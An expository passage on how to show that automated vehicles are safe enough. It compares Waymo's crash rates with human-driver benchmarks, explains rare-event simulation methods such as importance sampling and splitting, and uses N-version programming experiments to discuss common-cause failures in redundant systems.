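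The comparison must also count the same kinds of crash for human and automated drivers. Waymo has to report any contact that allegedly causes damage, however slight. In 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mile per hour. Police records of human driving omit many such minor collisions, so Waymo focuses on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag.

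NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Dividing the police-reported rate by 0.68 corrects for this and raises the human rate by 47%. Waymo applies the correction to its benchmark for all injury crashes, but not to its benchmarks for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy an airbag. If human drivers leave some of those crashes unreported too, the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

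The last step is to reweight the benchmark by where the fleet drives. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre. Their average is

0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 2 = 3 crashes per million miles.

A taxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving in the centre needs a different benchmark:

0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5 crashes per million miles.

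A fleet with 4 crashes per million miles would have a crash rate 33% higher than a human benchmark of 3 that ignores where people drive, but 20% lower than the rate of 5 for human drivers who cover the same streets in the same proportions. The analysts match the mix of streets by using many small areas.

Human crash benchmarks can't yet account for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the benchmark is too high for a fleet that drives mostly by day and too low for one that drives mostly at night. The results also provide little evidence about driving in snow, since none of Waymo's cities gets much of it.

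### 271 million driverless miles

Waymo's September 2026 update, still its latest in late November, covers the company's 271.3 million driverless miles through the end of June. It reports 841 fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, a reduction of 82.12%. Human drivers would therefore have had about 1,024 such crashes over the same distance (841 ÷ 0.8212), compared with Waymo's 183. The airbag and serious-injury counts in the table are calculated the same way. Waymo published the counts for particular road users and crash types itself.

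| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Pedestrian injury | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Cyclist injury | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Motorcycle injury | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63% to 92% |
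| Injury when one vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |

The intervals are calculated by assuming that Waymo's crash counts follow a Poisson distribution and that the human rate is known exactly. They therefore account for chance variation in Waymo's crash count but not for errors in the benchmark. The correction for unreported crashes is the easiest part of the benchmark to test. Without it, the expected number of injury crashes falls from 1,024 to about 696, and the reduction falls from 82% to 74%. An error in this correction could change the size of Waymo's advantage but not eliminate it.

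The serious crashes are the closest match to the catastrophes in the van example, and there are only three of them. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time, so the count could still rise. With three more, the reduction would be 90%.

Human drivers on these streets have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, or 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ per mile. The van's limit of 10⁻⁸ is 21 times as strict, so a regulator who required only human-level safety would allow far more serious injuries and deaths. Waymo's three crashes give a rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, just above the van's limit. But the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 × 10⁻⁸ to 3.2 × 10⁻⁸, which includes rates on both sides of the limit, so we can't tell whether a van that drove like this would comply. If the van had three such crashes, its makers would need about 775 million miles in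 total to show that it met the limit.

The estimated reduction has changed little as the mileage has grown. Over the first 7.14 million miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers. That 85% reduction was based on only about three crashes, where 20 would be expected at the human rate.

In its September announcement, Waymo (2026) used the estimate of 841 fewer crashes to claim that "at least 841 people" avoided injury. "At least" is too strong, because random variation alone gives the estimate a range of about 812 to 867 crashes. The number of people could well be higher than 841, though, since one crash can injure several people.

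### A check by the insurers' institute

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses federally required reports for Waymo's crashes and state police databases for human drivers' crashes. According to CBT News, the sample covers 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and 222 billion human miles.

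TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reported that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers 4.06, a reduction of 68%. The comparison included only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, judged from the written account of each incident. The Waymo rate corresponds to about 64 crashes, so the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 60% to 76%.

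The institute's 68% reduction is lower than Waymo's 82% because it includes many crashes without injuries. For injury crashes alone, the institute found an 81% reduction, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). This close match is good evidence that Waymo did not get its result by choosing a convenient benchmark. However, both analyses rely on crash reports that Waymo submitted to the government, so the match can't rule out errors in those reports.

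Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identified Austin as the one city where the advantage did not hold. The sample there was probably small, because Austin was the last of the four cities that Waymo entered, and the company's later data show 84% fewer injury crashes there over 21 million miles. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The result applies to the vehicles studied, and another company's cars would need their own evidence.

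### Why fatal crashes are missing

Waymo includes fatal crashes in its totals for serious and other injuries but doesn't report them separately because, it says, it hasn't driven far enough to find a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes. Only three crashes in its record caused serious injuries or worse, so at most three can have been fatal, unless a police report is missing.

How much further Waymo has to drive depends on the number of fatal crashes. The table uses the latest national rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles and treats each death as a separate event. The dates assume Waymo keeps its recent pace of about 50.7 million miles a quarter. The last column gives the chance that a fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would pass each test.

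| Deaths allowed | Miles to show, at 95% confidence, a rate no worse than the human one | When Waymo's total reaches this | Chance of passing if the true rate is 80% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 294 million | August 2026 | 55% |
| 1 | 465 million | June 2027 | 75% |
| 2 | 617 million | March 2028 | 87% |
| 3 | 760 million | November 2028 | 93% |

Waymo therefore needs between 300 and 800 million miles, and a test that a much safer fleet would probably pass takes at least 600 million. The company's own standard is a little stricter because it uses two-sided intervals, and would require 362 million miles even with no deaths. A benchmark for fatal crashes on city streets would change all these figures, since the national rate also covers fast rural roads.

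Serious-injury crashes are not a reliable substitute for the missing result on deaths, because nobody knows whether Waymo's ratio of serious crashes to deaths matches the human one. Fewer everyday crashes need not mean fewer of the rare, deadly ones. The human benchmark rate for serious or fatal crashes is about 20 times the national death rate. If the same ratio held for Waymo, three serious crashes would correspond to about 0.15 deaths.

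Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated how Waymo's car would have driven in them. The simulated car avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Because human drivers caused these crashes, simulating them can't show what new kinds of crash an automated car might cause.

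### The average driver, the sober driver and the newest car

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Of the 39,254 Americans who died on the roads in 2024, 11,904 died in crashes that involved an alcohol-impaired driver, according to Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. Removing those deaths but keeping all the miles lowers that year's death rate from 1.19 to 0.83 per 100 million miles. The rate for sober drivers is probably somewhat higher, because they can't avoid every crash with a drunk driver.

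Waymo says it can't produce a proper benchmark for sober drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive while impaired. As a rough check, if sober drivers had 30% fewer injury crashes than the average driver, they would have had 717 over Waymo's distance, and Waymo's 183 would still be 74% fewer. The choice of benchmark matters more for a fleet that only just matches the average driver, because it would fail against a sober one.

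People driving newer cars are another stricter benchmark, since these cars have better brakes and automatic safety features. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims using 25 million miles of Waymo driving. Waymo's rate of property damage claims was 88% lower than the rate for all human-driven vehicles and 86% lower than the rate for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. For bodily injury claims, the reductions were 92% and 90%. These figures imply that people in the newer cars had about 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers overall, so newer cars explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage. An earlier Swiss Re study found no injury claims, but it covered only 3.8 million miles.

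Some critics consider any American driver too low a bar. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" better than nothing but still an unlivable standard. In *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, Hatlestad (2026), a climate campaigner from San Diego, notes that American roads are far deadlier than those of other wealthy countries. Hoboken, New Jersey, has had no traffic deaths since 2017, and Helsinki went a year without one, largely by slowing its traffic. A limit based on the American record would make the danger of that country's roads part of the standard.

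The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, worries more about the opposite mistake. Its chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless but accept human drivers' safety record. Waymo also cites a RAND model in which releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That result is a good argument for allowing such cars on the road, but a weaker one for keeping the limit at the human average once some fleets have shown they can do far better.

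### Many software versions in one average

Waymo's record pools every version of its software because dividing the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group. Its researchers point out that studies of automatic braking similarly pool several manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for measuring a technology's past performance, but a licence applies to the version that will be driving in future.

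Subtracting Waymo's totals to the end of March 2026 from those to the end of June gives a rough estimate for the latest quarter of 27 injury crashes in 50.7 million miles, provided that the company did not revise older cases. That is about 0.53 crashes per million miles, compared with 0.71 before April. The human benchmark was also lower for the added miles, at about 3.2 crashes per million instead of 3.9, probably because the fleet drove on easier streets. Waymo's rate was 83% below the benchmark in that quarter and 82% below it before, so there is little sign that the software improved or got worse.

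Three months of driving produces enough injury crashes for a check like this, but too few serious ones. If a new version doubled Waymo's rate of serious crashes, it would cause only about 0.4 of them in a month of 17 million miles. Waymo relies instead on tests before each release and on a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is not unreasonable.

### Who bears the remaining risk

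Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that beating the average human driver is not enough. One reason he gives is that an automated fleet could reduce total injuries while shifting risk onto people who never chose to ride in it, such as pedestrians. A car that protected its passengers very well but hit slightly more children than human drivers do could pass a test based on total injuries.

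Waymo's figures show no increase in risk for any group they cover. Pedestrian injuries fell by more than injuries overall, and the low end of the interval for pedestrians is an 84% reduction. The smallest improvement is in crashes where one vehicle hits another from behind, which make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of the human benchmark. In the institute's study, Waymo cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, while other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo cars only 40% less often, according to Smart Cities Dive. People in the vehicles behind therefore gain less than most. The data can't show whether risk rose for small groups, such as wheelchair users or children near schools, because nobody has a benchmark for them.

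Counting crashes per mile can also hide added risk. Hatlestad writes that Waymo's cars had no passenger for nearly half of the 121 million miles they drove in California over 18 months. Waymo replies that empty seats can't explain its results, because its injury figures include people outside the car and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. But a passenger who switches from a private car to a robotaxi may cause almost two miles of driving for each mile travelled. The reduction in injury crashes would then be about 64% per passenger mile, instead of 82% per mile driven.

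Waymo adds that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% before its service increased the number of crashes. This arithmetic is wrong, and it understates Waymo's case for trips that replace driving. At 18% of the human rate, 5.6 Waymo miles cause as many injury crashes as one human mile. The service therefore reduces crashes if it replaces more than one mile of human driving for every 5.6 miles it drives, including miles without passengers. A trip that replaces a bus ride or a walk removes no human driving, so it can only add to the total.

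### Failures that an average does not excuse

Koopman also objects that a good average safety record does not excuse driving that would count as negligent in a person. For example, a human driver who illegally passes a stopped school bus cannot use a previously perfect record as a defence.

Waymo's crash rates were excellent in 2026, but in November California barred its cars from freeways after several drove into active construction zones (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). The company then stopped freeway driving across the country and issued two recalls, although it knew of no collisions or injuries involving closed lanes. NHTSA was also investigating nearly 3,000 of its cars over violations around stopped school buses. Most of those violations came after a software update that should have prevented them.

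Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, so it could not have revealed the freeway problem. The school bus problem would not appear in any crash rate until a car hit a child. Both are systematic faults of the kind that aviation regulators leave to development assurance. According to the figures, such cars are still safer on average, but that is no reason for a company to leave a known fault in place when it could repair it. Under the British ALARP principle, the company would also be expected to make the repair.

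### What the law asks for

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a stricter benchmark than the average driver. Its safety principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, which excludes drunk and distracted ones. They must also aim to make roads safer overall, so any increase in miles driven matters as well as crashes per mile. The Act sets no numerical threshold, and anyone trying to calculate one would face the same problem as Waymo, because nobody knows how many miles careful drivers cover.

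UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention. Such a system must not cause a collision that was reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To help decide what was preventable, the regulation includes models of how a competent and careful driver would react. It makes almost no use of rates, so each collision is a matter for judgement, and a good average can't compensate for an avoidable crash. But testers can check only the situations that somebody thought to include.

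The European Union comes closest to specifying a tolerable death rate. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, lets manufacturers propose their own acceptance criteria but gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative figure. At 30 miles per hour, that is about a third of the current American death rate per mile. At the van's 20 miles per hour, it is one death per 200 million miles. Demonstrating that rate from driving data alone would take 600 million miles without a death, more than twice the distance Waymo had covered by June 2026.

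## Simulated and accelerated testing for rare failures

The van's makers could simulate most of those 600 million miles. Simulated trips hurt nobody, and testers can make dangerous situations far more common than they really are, then correct for this when they calculate the failure rate. Simulation can demonstrate far lower failure rates than any road test could, but only for a simulated van in simulated traffic.

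### Plain sampling

The simplest method is to draw each run's conditions at random in their natural proportions and count the failures. *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers* (Xie, Krupa and Bemporad, 2026) used this method to test a neural network that controls a simulated chemical reactor. The network imitates a conventional controller that takes over 3,000 times as long to compute each command. A run passed only if the reactor's temperature and concentration stayed within limits and a mathematical condition for stability held throughout.

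Xie and colleagues wanted 99.9999% confidence that each property fails in at most one run in 10,000. The formula for failure-free tests gives about 138,000 runs for one property. They calculated a minimum of 145,087 runs, which matches the formula if two properties share the permitted one-in-a-million chance of error. They carried out 150,000 runs without a violation.

Showing with 95% confidence that the van meets its limit of 5 × 10⁻⁸ catastrophes per trip would take 60 million trips without a catastrophe. If the simulator ran no faster than real time, 10,000 computers would need two months to simulate that many trips for each version of the policy.

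### Oversampling the dangerous cases

In *importance sampling*, testers draw dangerous cases more often than they occur and give each result a weight to correct for it. If P(x) is the natural probability of trip x and q(x) its probability in the test, the weight is

w(x) = P(x) ÷ q(x),

and the estimated crash probability is the average of w(x) × C(x), where C is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked lorry on one trip in 1,000, the van hits one in 100 of these pedestrians, and it never crashes otherwise. Its crash probability is then 10⁻⁵ per trip. The testers put such a pedestrian into half of the simulated trips, so each crash gets a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002.

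| In 100,000 simulated trips | Plain sampling | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Trips with a hidden pedestrian | 100 | 50,000 |
| Expected crashes | 1 | 500 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.002 |
| Average estimate of the crash probability | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Variance of one trip's result | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Typical error of the estimate | 100% | 4.5% |

The variance is 500 times lower, so the testers need only a five-hundredth as many trips for the same precision.

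### Crashes that nobody thought to oversample

Suppose the van also crashes on one trip in 100,000 because low sun hides a cyclist at a country junction. The true crash probability is then 2 × 10⁻⁵. To include more hidden pedestrians, the testers simulate mostly narrow town streets, which makes the cyclist crash a hundred times rarer in the test than in reality. There is a 99% chance that 100,000 simulated trips will include no cyclist crash, in which case the estimate will be about half the true value. If one does occur, it has a weight of 100, and the estimate jumps to about fifty times the true value.

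The estimate is still correct on average, but in nearly every test it is too low. The testers get no warning, because the 500 pedestrian crashes are consistent with one another and the calculated error stays at about 4.5%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates how often language models produce rare harmful outputs, calls this problem under-coverage. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) found that a standard adaptive method missed one of three separate failure regions in an artificial example and gave a biased failure probability. Sampling more widely around the failures already found helped reach the missing region.

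Another precaution is to draw only a share α of the trips from the dangerous cases and the rest in their natural proportions. No weight can then exceed 1 ÷ (1 − α), which is 2 when α is one half. But importance sampling saves work only on failures that the testers can already locate. When α is one half, an unforeseen kind of crash appears only half as often as in plain sampling, so ruling it out takes twice as many trips.

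*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* uses this kind of mixture to check sets of starting conditions that a simplified model classes as safe. In one case, a car had to brake behind another. The simplified model assumed braking at 8 metres per second squared, but the simulator allowed only 3, and 0.845% of the supposedly safe starts ended in a collision. These starts lay in a thin strip at the edge of the set, which the program sampled more heavily once a statistical model had learned where it was. In a second case, a simulated drone had to stay within a range of heights. After a million runs, the upper bound on its failure probability was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for plain sampling. The true value was about 1.37%.

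The bound holds at a chosen confidence for any finite number of runs, whereas importance sampling often gives only an estimate. However, the bound includes a safety margin that remains even when no failures occur. At 99.9999% confidence, this margin is at least 34 ÷ N after N runs, while an ordinary failure-free test gives a bound of 13.8 ÷ N. The method is useful for measuring failure rates near 1%, but certifying a rate of 10⁻⁹ with it would take at least 34 billion runs, more than twice as many as plain sampling.

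### Splitting a rare crash into common steps

*Splitting* breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, write the probability of a dangerous event as a product:

P(crash) = P(gap below L₁) × P(gap below L₂, given that it is below L₁) × …

The gap is the smallest distance between the vehicle and anything else during a trip. Each L is smaller than the one before, and the last L represents contact. *Subset simulation* uses the same decomposition.

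The van's testers might simulate 1,000 trips and keep the 100 with the smallest gaps. They copy these trips and vary them at random, for example by changing when a pedestrian sets off. A rule for accepting or rejecting each change keeps the trips in their natural proportions among all trips with gaps that small. The testers then keep the 100 with the smallest gaps again and repeat the process. If they reach contact after eight rounds, the estimated crash probability is (1/10)⁸ = 10⁻⁸.

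If the trips were independent, these 8,000 trips would give a typical error of 27%. Plain sampling would need about 1.4 billion trips to do as well. The actual reduction in trips is smaller, because copies resemble their originals and testers must vary each one several times. But estimating the rate of a crash ten times rarer takes only one more round, while plain sampling would need ten times as many trips.

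Norden and colleagues applied splitting to OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system for motorways. They estimated one failure per 1,250 miles, using about a hundredth of the simulations that plain sampling would need. At that rate, the 10 million miles OpenPilot had already driven would have included about 8,000 failures, yet they note a lack of publicly discussed incidents. The drivers who supervise OpenPilot may have prevented most of the accidents, or the simulated traffic may have been harsher than real traffic, but the simulation can't show which explanation is right.

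Splitting works best when a crash comes at the end of a gradual approach. But if the van mistakes a pushchair for a shadow only in certain light, most trips in that light will still pass without a close call. The testers may discard all those trips in the first round and keep ones in which the van squeezed past parked cars. According to *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests automated driving, practitioners already use similar methods but struggle when a scenario has many variables.

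### Searching for failures without estimating their frequency

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Only the third measures how often failures happen, so only its result can be compared with a tolerable rate.

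*Adaptive stress testing* searches for likely failures by training a second program to disturb the simulation. That program earns a higher score for causing a crash with more plausible disturbances. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while the program adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

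In 2,000 plain simulations, which took 26 hours, the truck never crashed. Under adaptive stress testing, it crashed in 94.6% of 300 runs. That percentage measures how well the program had learned to cause crashes, not how often the truck would crash in service. The plain simulations are better evidence of the crash rate in service, but they support only an upper limit of about one crash in 670 such manoeuvres.

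The search is still very useful for repairing faults. The same pattern of errors caused a crash in all 100 runs when the vehicle cut in 5 metres further away and in all 100 when it cut in 5 metres closer, which gave engineers a reproducible weakness to investigate. But Warner and colleagues warn that adaptive stress testing tends to find the same type of failure repeatedly. A second method, which learned to generate many different disturbances, caused crashes in only 3.1% of runs, but these crashes were more varied and more likely to occur. Fixing every crash that such a search finds does not show that the remaining ones are rare.

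### Teaching the surrounding traffic to test the car

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) combines a learned search with importance sampling. The simulated vehicles around the car being tested drive as people did in large sets of recorded trips. At selected moments, a trained neural network sets the probability that one of these vehicles makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in sharply. The method then weights each crash to correct for how unlikely the manoeuvre was.

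A trip's weight is the product of the ratios P ÷ q for all its steps. Altering every vehicle every tenth of a second would multiply thousands of ratios and make the weights useless, so the method alters vehicles at only a few moments. Feng and colleagues also left uneventful moments out of the training data, which removed more than 99% of the steps. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the network learned nothing because crashes were so rare.

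They also found that if the network gathered its own training data, it could miss a likely kind of crash and never learn about it, or even learn to avoid crashes that were hard to evaluate. The resulting test underestimated the crash rate. They prevented this by collecting the data with a fixed rule that made a hostile manoeuvre 1% of the time.

The method was checked against about 234 million plain simulations, each covering 400 metres on a two-lane motorway. These had a crash rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per run, or 37 crashes. In the accelerated test, 0.32% of 3.15 million runs had crashes, and the weighted estimate agreed with the plain one. For a 30% margin of error, the accelerated test needed an average of 91,000 runs, while plain simulation needed 190 million, about 2,100 times as many.

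This is a strong check, though 37 crashes determine the true simulated rate only to within about a third at 95% confidence. The rate is also about 6 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per mile, roughly 60 times the van's limit for catastrophes. At much lower rates, no one can run enough plain simulations to repeat the comparison.

The claimed 100,000-fold speed-up comes from tests in which a real car drove among virtual vehicles on two tracks in Michigan. The estimates reached the same 30% margin after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, while plain testing would have needed over 20 million on each, too many to run as a check on the result. The traffic models were also simpler than in the main simulations. The car received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so the tests covered its decisions but not its ability to recognize vehicles with its cameras and other sensors.

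### What a simulated rate depends on

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they equal the result of plain runs in the same simulator. This does not establish that they match the rate on the road. Work by He and colleagues shows that the real rate can exceed the simulated one by at most the sum of three errors: sampling error, differences between the simulated and real machine, and differences between the simulated and real surroundings. More runs reduce only the sampling error.

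The result depends directly on the assumed frequency of each scenario. If pedestrians step out from behind lorries on one trip in 500 instead of the assumed one in 1,000, the van's crash probability is twice the estimate, even though the calculated error was only 4.5%.

The behaviour of other road users matters just as much. The traffic simulator Feng and colleagues used has driver models designed never to crash, so they had to replace these with models based on recorded driving. The recordings came from programmes at the University of Michigan, and drivers elsewhere may behave differently.

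Sensor errors are especially easy to oversimplify. In the reactor example, the measurement error could never exceed twice its assumed standard deviation, so none of the 150,000 runs included a broken sensor. Warner and colleagues sensibly assumed larger errors than a sensor meeting its specification should have, but they calculated the likelihood of each moment's error separately. A real sensor may misplace a vehicle in the same direction for several seconds, which their model would treat as extremely unlikely.

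### A missing failure mode sets a floor

Suppose a simulation gives the van a catastrophe rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, with negligible sampling error, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the simulator omits a way of failing. If this failure would happen once in 10,000 hours, the expected rate is

10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ per hour,

about a hundred times the computed figure.

| Rate of the omitted failure, if it exists | Expected catastrophes per hour | Multiple of the computed rate |
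|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ per hour | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 11 |
| 10⁻⁴ per hour | 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ | 101 |
| 10⁻³ per hour | 1.001 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,001 |

Improving the computed rate from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² would barely change the last three rows. The assumption of one in a thousand is also generous, because to support it from experience at 95% confidence, the makers would need about 3,000 comparable simulators, none of which had omitted a serious failure.

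Real driving can lower this floor. A million hours on the road would almost certainly reveal an omitted failure with a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour or more. A failure with a rate of 10⁻⁶ would have a 37% chance of remaining hidden, but if the vans completed those hours without a catastrophe, it would add only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour to the expected rate. This calculation still depends on the one-in-a-thousand figure.

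### Checking simulators against near misses

Developers can argue that near misses let them check a simulator against real driving. Near misses are far more common than crashes, so developers can record thousands of them with a modest fleet and compare their frequency and severity with those in the simulation. If the simulator produces too few sudden cut-ins or too many gentle ones, its makers can correct it.

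Analysts can also estimate the crash rate from near misses, without a simulator. He et al. describe a method based on *post-encroachment time*, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. A crash corresponds to a value below zero. Analysts fit a curve to the smallest observed values and extend it past zero to estimate how often crashes occur. In most practical cases, however, the method's assumptions may not hold, and small errors in fitting the curve can carry over into the estimate.

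A simulator can also match the total number of near misses but omit the failures that matter most. Suppose a fleet records 10,000 near misses, 50 of them from a recognition fault that the simulator lacks. The total varies randomly by about 100, so comparing totals won't reveal the fault. If one in 10,000 ordinary near misses becomes a crash, but one in ten of those from the fault does, we should expect about one crash from ordinary causes and five from the fault. Investigators might find the fault by examining each near miss, provided the van's records show what it failed to detect.

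## Reaching untestable rates through redundancy and monitors

No aircraft maker has run a flight-control system for the 3 billion hours needed to demonstrate the 10⁻⁹ target. Makers instead calculate the system's failure rate from the rates of its parts, which fail often enough to measure. The result depends on how often the parts fail together.

### Two brakes with a shared fault

Suppose the van has two emergency brakes, one that relies on a camera and one that relies on radar. Each fails on one demand in 10,000, and either can stop the van alone. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail is

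10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸ per demand.

Demonstrating 10⁻⁸ directly at 95% confidence would take 300 million demands without a failure. Demonstrating 10⁻⁴ takes only 30,000 for each brake.

Now suppose that 1% of the camera brake's failures come from a fault that also disables the radar brake, such as a leak in a hydraulic line that serves both. The probability that both fail becomes

0.01 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.99 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ per demand,

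which is a hundred times higher. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*.

| Share of the camera brake's failures that also disable the radar brake | Probability that both fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.01% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1% | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 10⁻⁵ |

Adding a third brake to a hydraulic line would not protect against a leak in that line. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), cite an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

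Two channels can also fail together without sharing any part, because some situations are hard for both. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain that when one channel fails, the situation was probably a difficult one, so the other channel is more likely to fail too. Suppose 1% of demands are difficult, each brake fails on 1% of those, and neither ever fails on an easy one. Each brake then fails on one demand in 10,000, as before, but both fail on

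0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶

of demands, again a hundred times the product of their failure rates. Two neural networks that learned from the same images are likely to have this problem, because they will tend to find the same images difficult.

### Why tests cannot establish independence

Engineers can give physical parts separate casings and power supplies, so it is reasonable to assume the parts fail nearly independently. Programs fail because of mistakes in human reasoning, and no physical law prevents two programmers from making the same mistake. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, an earlier version of their paper on testing times, Butler and Finelli (1991) argue that experiments can't justify assuming that programs fail independently either.

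Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that vote on every output, so the system fails only if at least two versions fail at once. If each version fails independently on one run in a million, the system fails on about 3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹² of runs. At one run per second, that is about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Without assuming independence, they can say only that the probability of failure in an hour is between zero and about one in 100.

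To narrow that range, testers need to know how often each pair of versions fails together. The system fails at least as often as each pair does, so a system limit of 10⁻⁹ requires every pair to meet 10⁻⁹. Showing that one pair meets this limit takes as long as testing the whole system.

A long test without a joint failure can be misleading. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test has a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Testers who took this as proof of independence would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, when the true rate is over 300 times higher. Experiments can therefore refute independence when programs fail often, but they can't confirm it at the rates aviation requires.

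### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson carried out the best-known test of independence. Students at two American universities, who were told not to discuss the work with one another, wrote 27 programs from a single specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

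Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

The shared mistakes were subtle. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. The programs that failed together came from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain their shared failures.

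Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of using several versions of a program, and his former students objected that the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were small and casually developed. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates were available. A later NASA experiment with 20 versions also found that the versions did not fail independently.

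Voting among groups of three programs prevented about 94% of failures, reducing the average failure rate to 0.004%. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about one in a million, nearly 40 times lower. Programmers have begun to experiment with the method again because language models have made code cheap, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). But when the same model writes several versions, it is an obvious source of shared mistakes.

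### A channel simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid having to measure joint failures by making one channel very simple. Their example is again the reactor protection system at Sizewell B. The main channel has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it has no faults. The backup is hard-wired and does much less, so engineers might be able to argue that its design has no faults.

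Let p be the probability that the main channel fails on a demand, and let s be the probability that the backup has any design fault. Littlewood and Rushby prove that

probability that both fail ≤ p × s.

We can multiply the probabilities because whether the backup has a fault is independent of when the main channel fails. The bound is cautious because it assumes that a faulty backup fails every time the main channel does. With p at one in 1,000 and s at one in 100, the system's failure probability is at most one in 100,000.

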